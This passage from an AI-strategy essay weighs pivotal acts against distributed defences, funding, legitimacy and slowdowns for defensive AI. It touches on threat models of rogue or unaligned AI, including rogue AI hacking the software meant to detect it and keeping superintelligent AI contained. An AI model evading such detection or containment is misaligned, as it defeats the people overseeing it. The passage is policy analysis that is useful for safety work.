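Dai also objects that an AI system deferring to its users will repeat their mistakes, which unaligned rivals can exploit. Christiano replies that the system should follow what users would want on reflection, not just their immediate wishes, and that it would learn this from an even smarter AI. But he shares the worry that some people will simply hand their resources to an unaligned AI system, which a moonshot can't prevent just by making its own system safe.

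### Critch's objection and the question of legitimacy

Even if a safe system could carry out a pivotal act, planning one might do harm. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considers a developer that intends to shut down all other advanced AI projects by force. It would need staff who accepted its hostility towards the rest of the world, and they would probably come to distrust each other too. Rivals would fear sabotage, race harder and take more risks. Once the developer had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

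These harms can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a plan has a 10 per cent chance of success, and success would lower the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. The expected reduction is 1.5 points. If the plan makes rivals race and this raises the risk by 2 points, it does more harm than good.

Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think AI developers should plan to build them. He would rather developers demonstrate dangerous capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many states and companies could each contribute part of an "AI immune system". It would combine a much more secure internet with devices that shut down computers running rogue AI.

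Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would be complex enough for that AI to hack. Critch's distributed process seems more legitimate than one company acting alone, but it would still need consent or force to restrain people who hadn't joined.

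Governments might also try to stop the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. A proof of safety might not reassure those states, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner could be more useful against the owner's enemies.

The objection is much weaker against ordinary defence. A company can repair its own software without anyone's permission, and a country that publishes verified programs or better mask designs protects its rivals too. Defences that one country keeps to itself are riskier, because a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack.

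### Who would pay for it and run it

LawZero raised $30 million for its launch, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Since then, the Gates Foundation has given it a grant (LawZero, 2025) and Nvidia has donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026). A developer earning $4 billion a month takes in $30 million in less than six hours. Donations may pay for a prototype, but protecting a country would cost much more.

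States have the money and often a selfish reason to spend it. Suppose that securing some widely used software costs $2 billion and prevents $20 billion of damage worldwide. A country that would suffer a quarter of the damage saves $5 billion, so it should pay even if nobody else contributes. A country that would suffer 5 per cent saves only $1 billion and would do better to wait for others. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core element of a competitive national AI strategy.

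An international body would be more legitimate for anything that restrains other countries, such as monitoring their computers. But its members would first have to agree on whom it represents and how much weight each gets, a difficulty Kolly and Segerie raise about Dalrymple's bargaining process. Agreement on research may be easier. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of international research priorities, includes a chapter on societal resilience.

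A coalition of developers could start soonest because it already has the best models. Developers can secure shared software without asking rivals to stop anything, as Anthropic did for open-source libraries. But they should not decide when to disable someone else's computers, because they would profit from it.

### Whether a slowdown would make a weaker system sufficient

According to a comment on Critch's essay, a plan with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. A coordinated slowdown, for example, uses political ability to stop the attackers' AI from improving while the safe system catches up.

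Suppose the ability of mainstream AI doubles every year and the safe system is three years behind, so it has 12.5 per cent of the attackers' ability. In the earlier model, that is enough when stopping a $1 attack costs $2 but far too little when it costs $10. If mainstream AI stopped improving for two years while work on the safe system continued, the gap would shrink to one year and the safe system would have 50 per cent of the attackers' ability, just enough for the $10 case. A single 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposed would raise the safe system's share only to about 15 per cent.

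A slowdown would have to bind anyone who might attack. Criminals could keep using models they had already downloaded, and a country that secretly continued AI development would gain on everyone else. Verification tools would help with this before any safe AI was ready. One aim of Dalrymple's original programme was to let countries check certificates showing that each other's AI systems complied with agreed rules.

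Dalrymple thinks that if the world paused, people could keep even superintelligent AI contained for at least another 20 years and use it only for problems with unique answers. He considers a general pause unlikely without a serious warning, but thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict their most capable models to vetted organisations. The two countries could keep racing each other, so the agreement wouldn't end the acute risk period. But it would keep the strongest models away from most criminals and terrorists, and a weaker defensive system would have a better chance against them.
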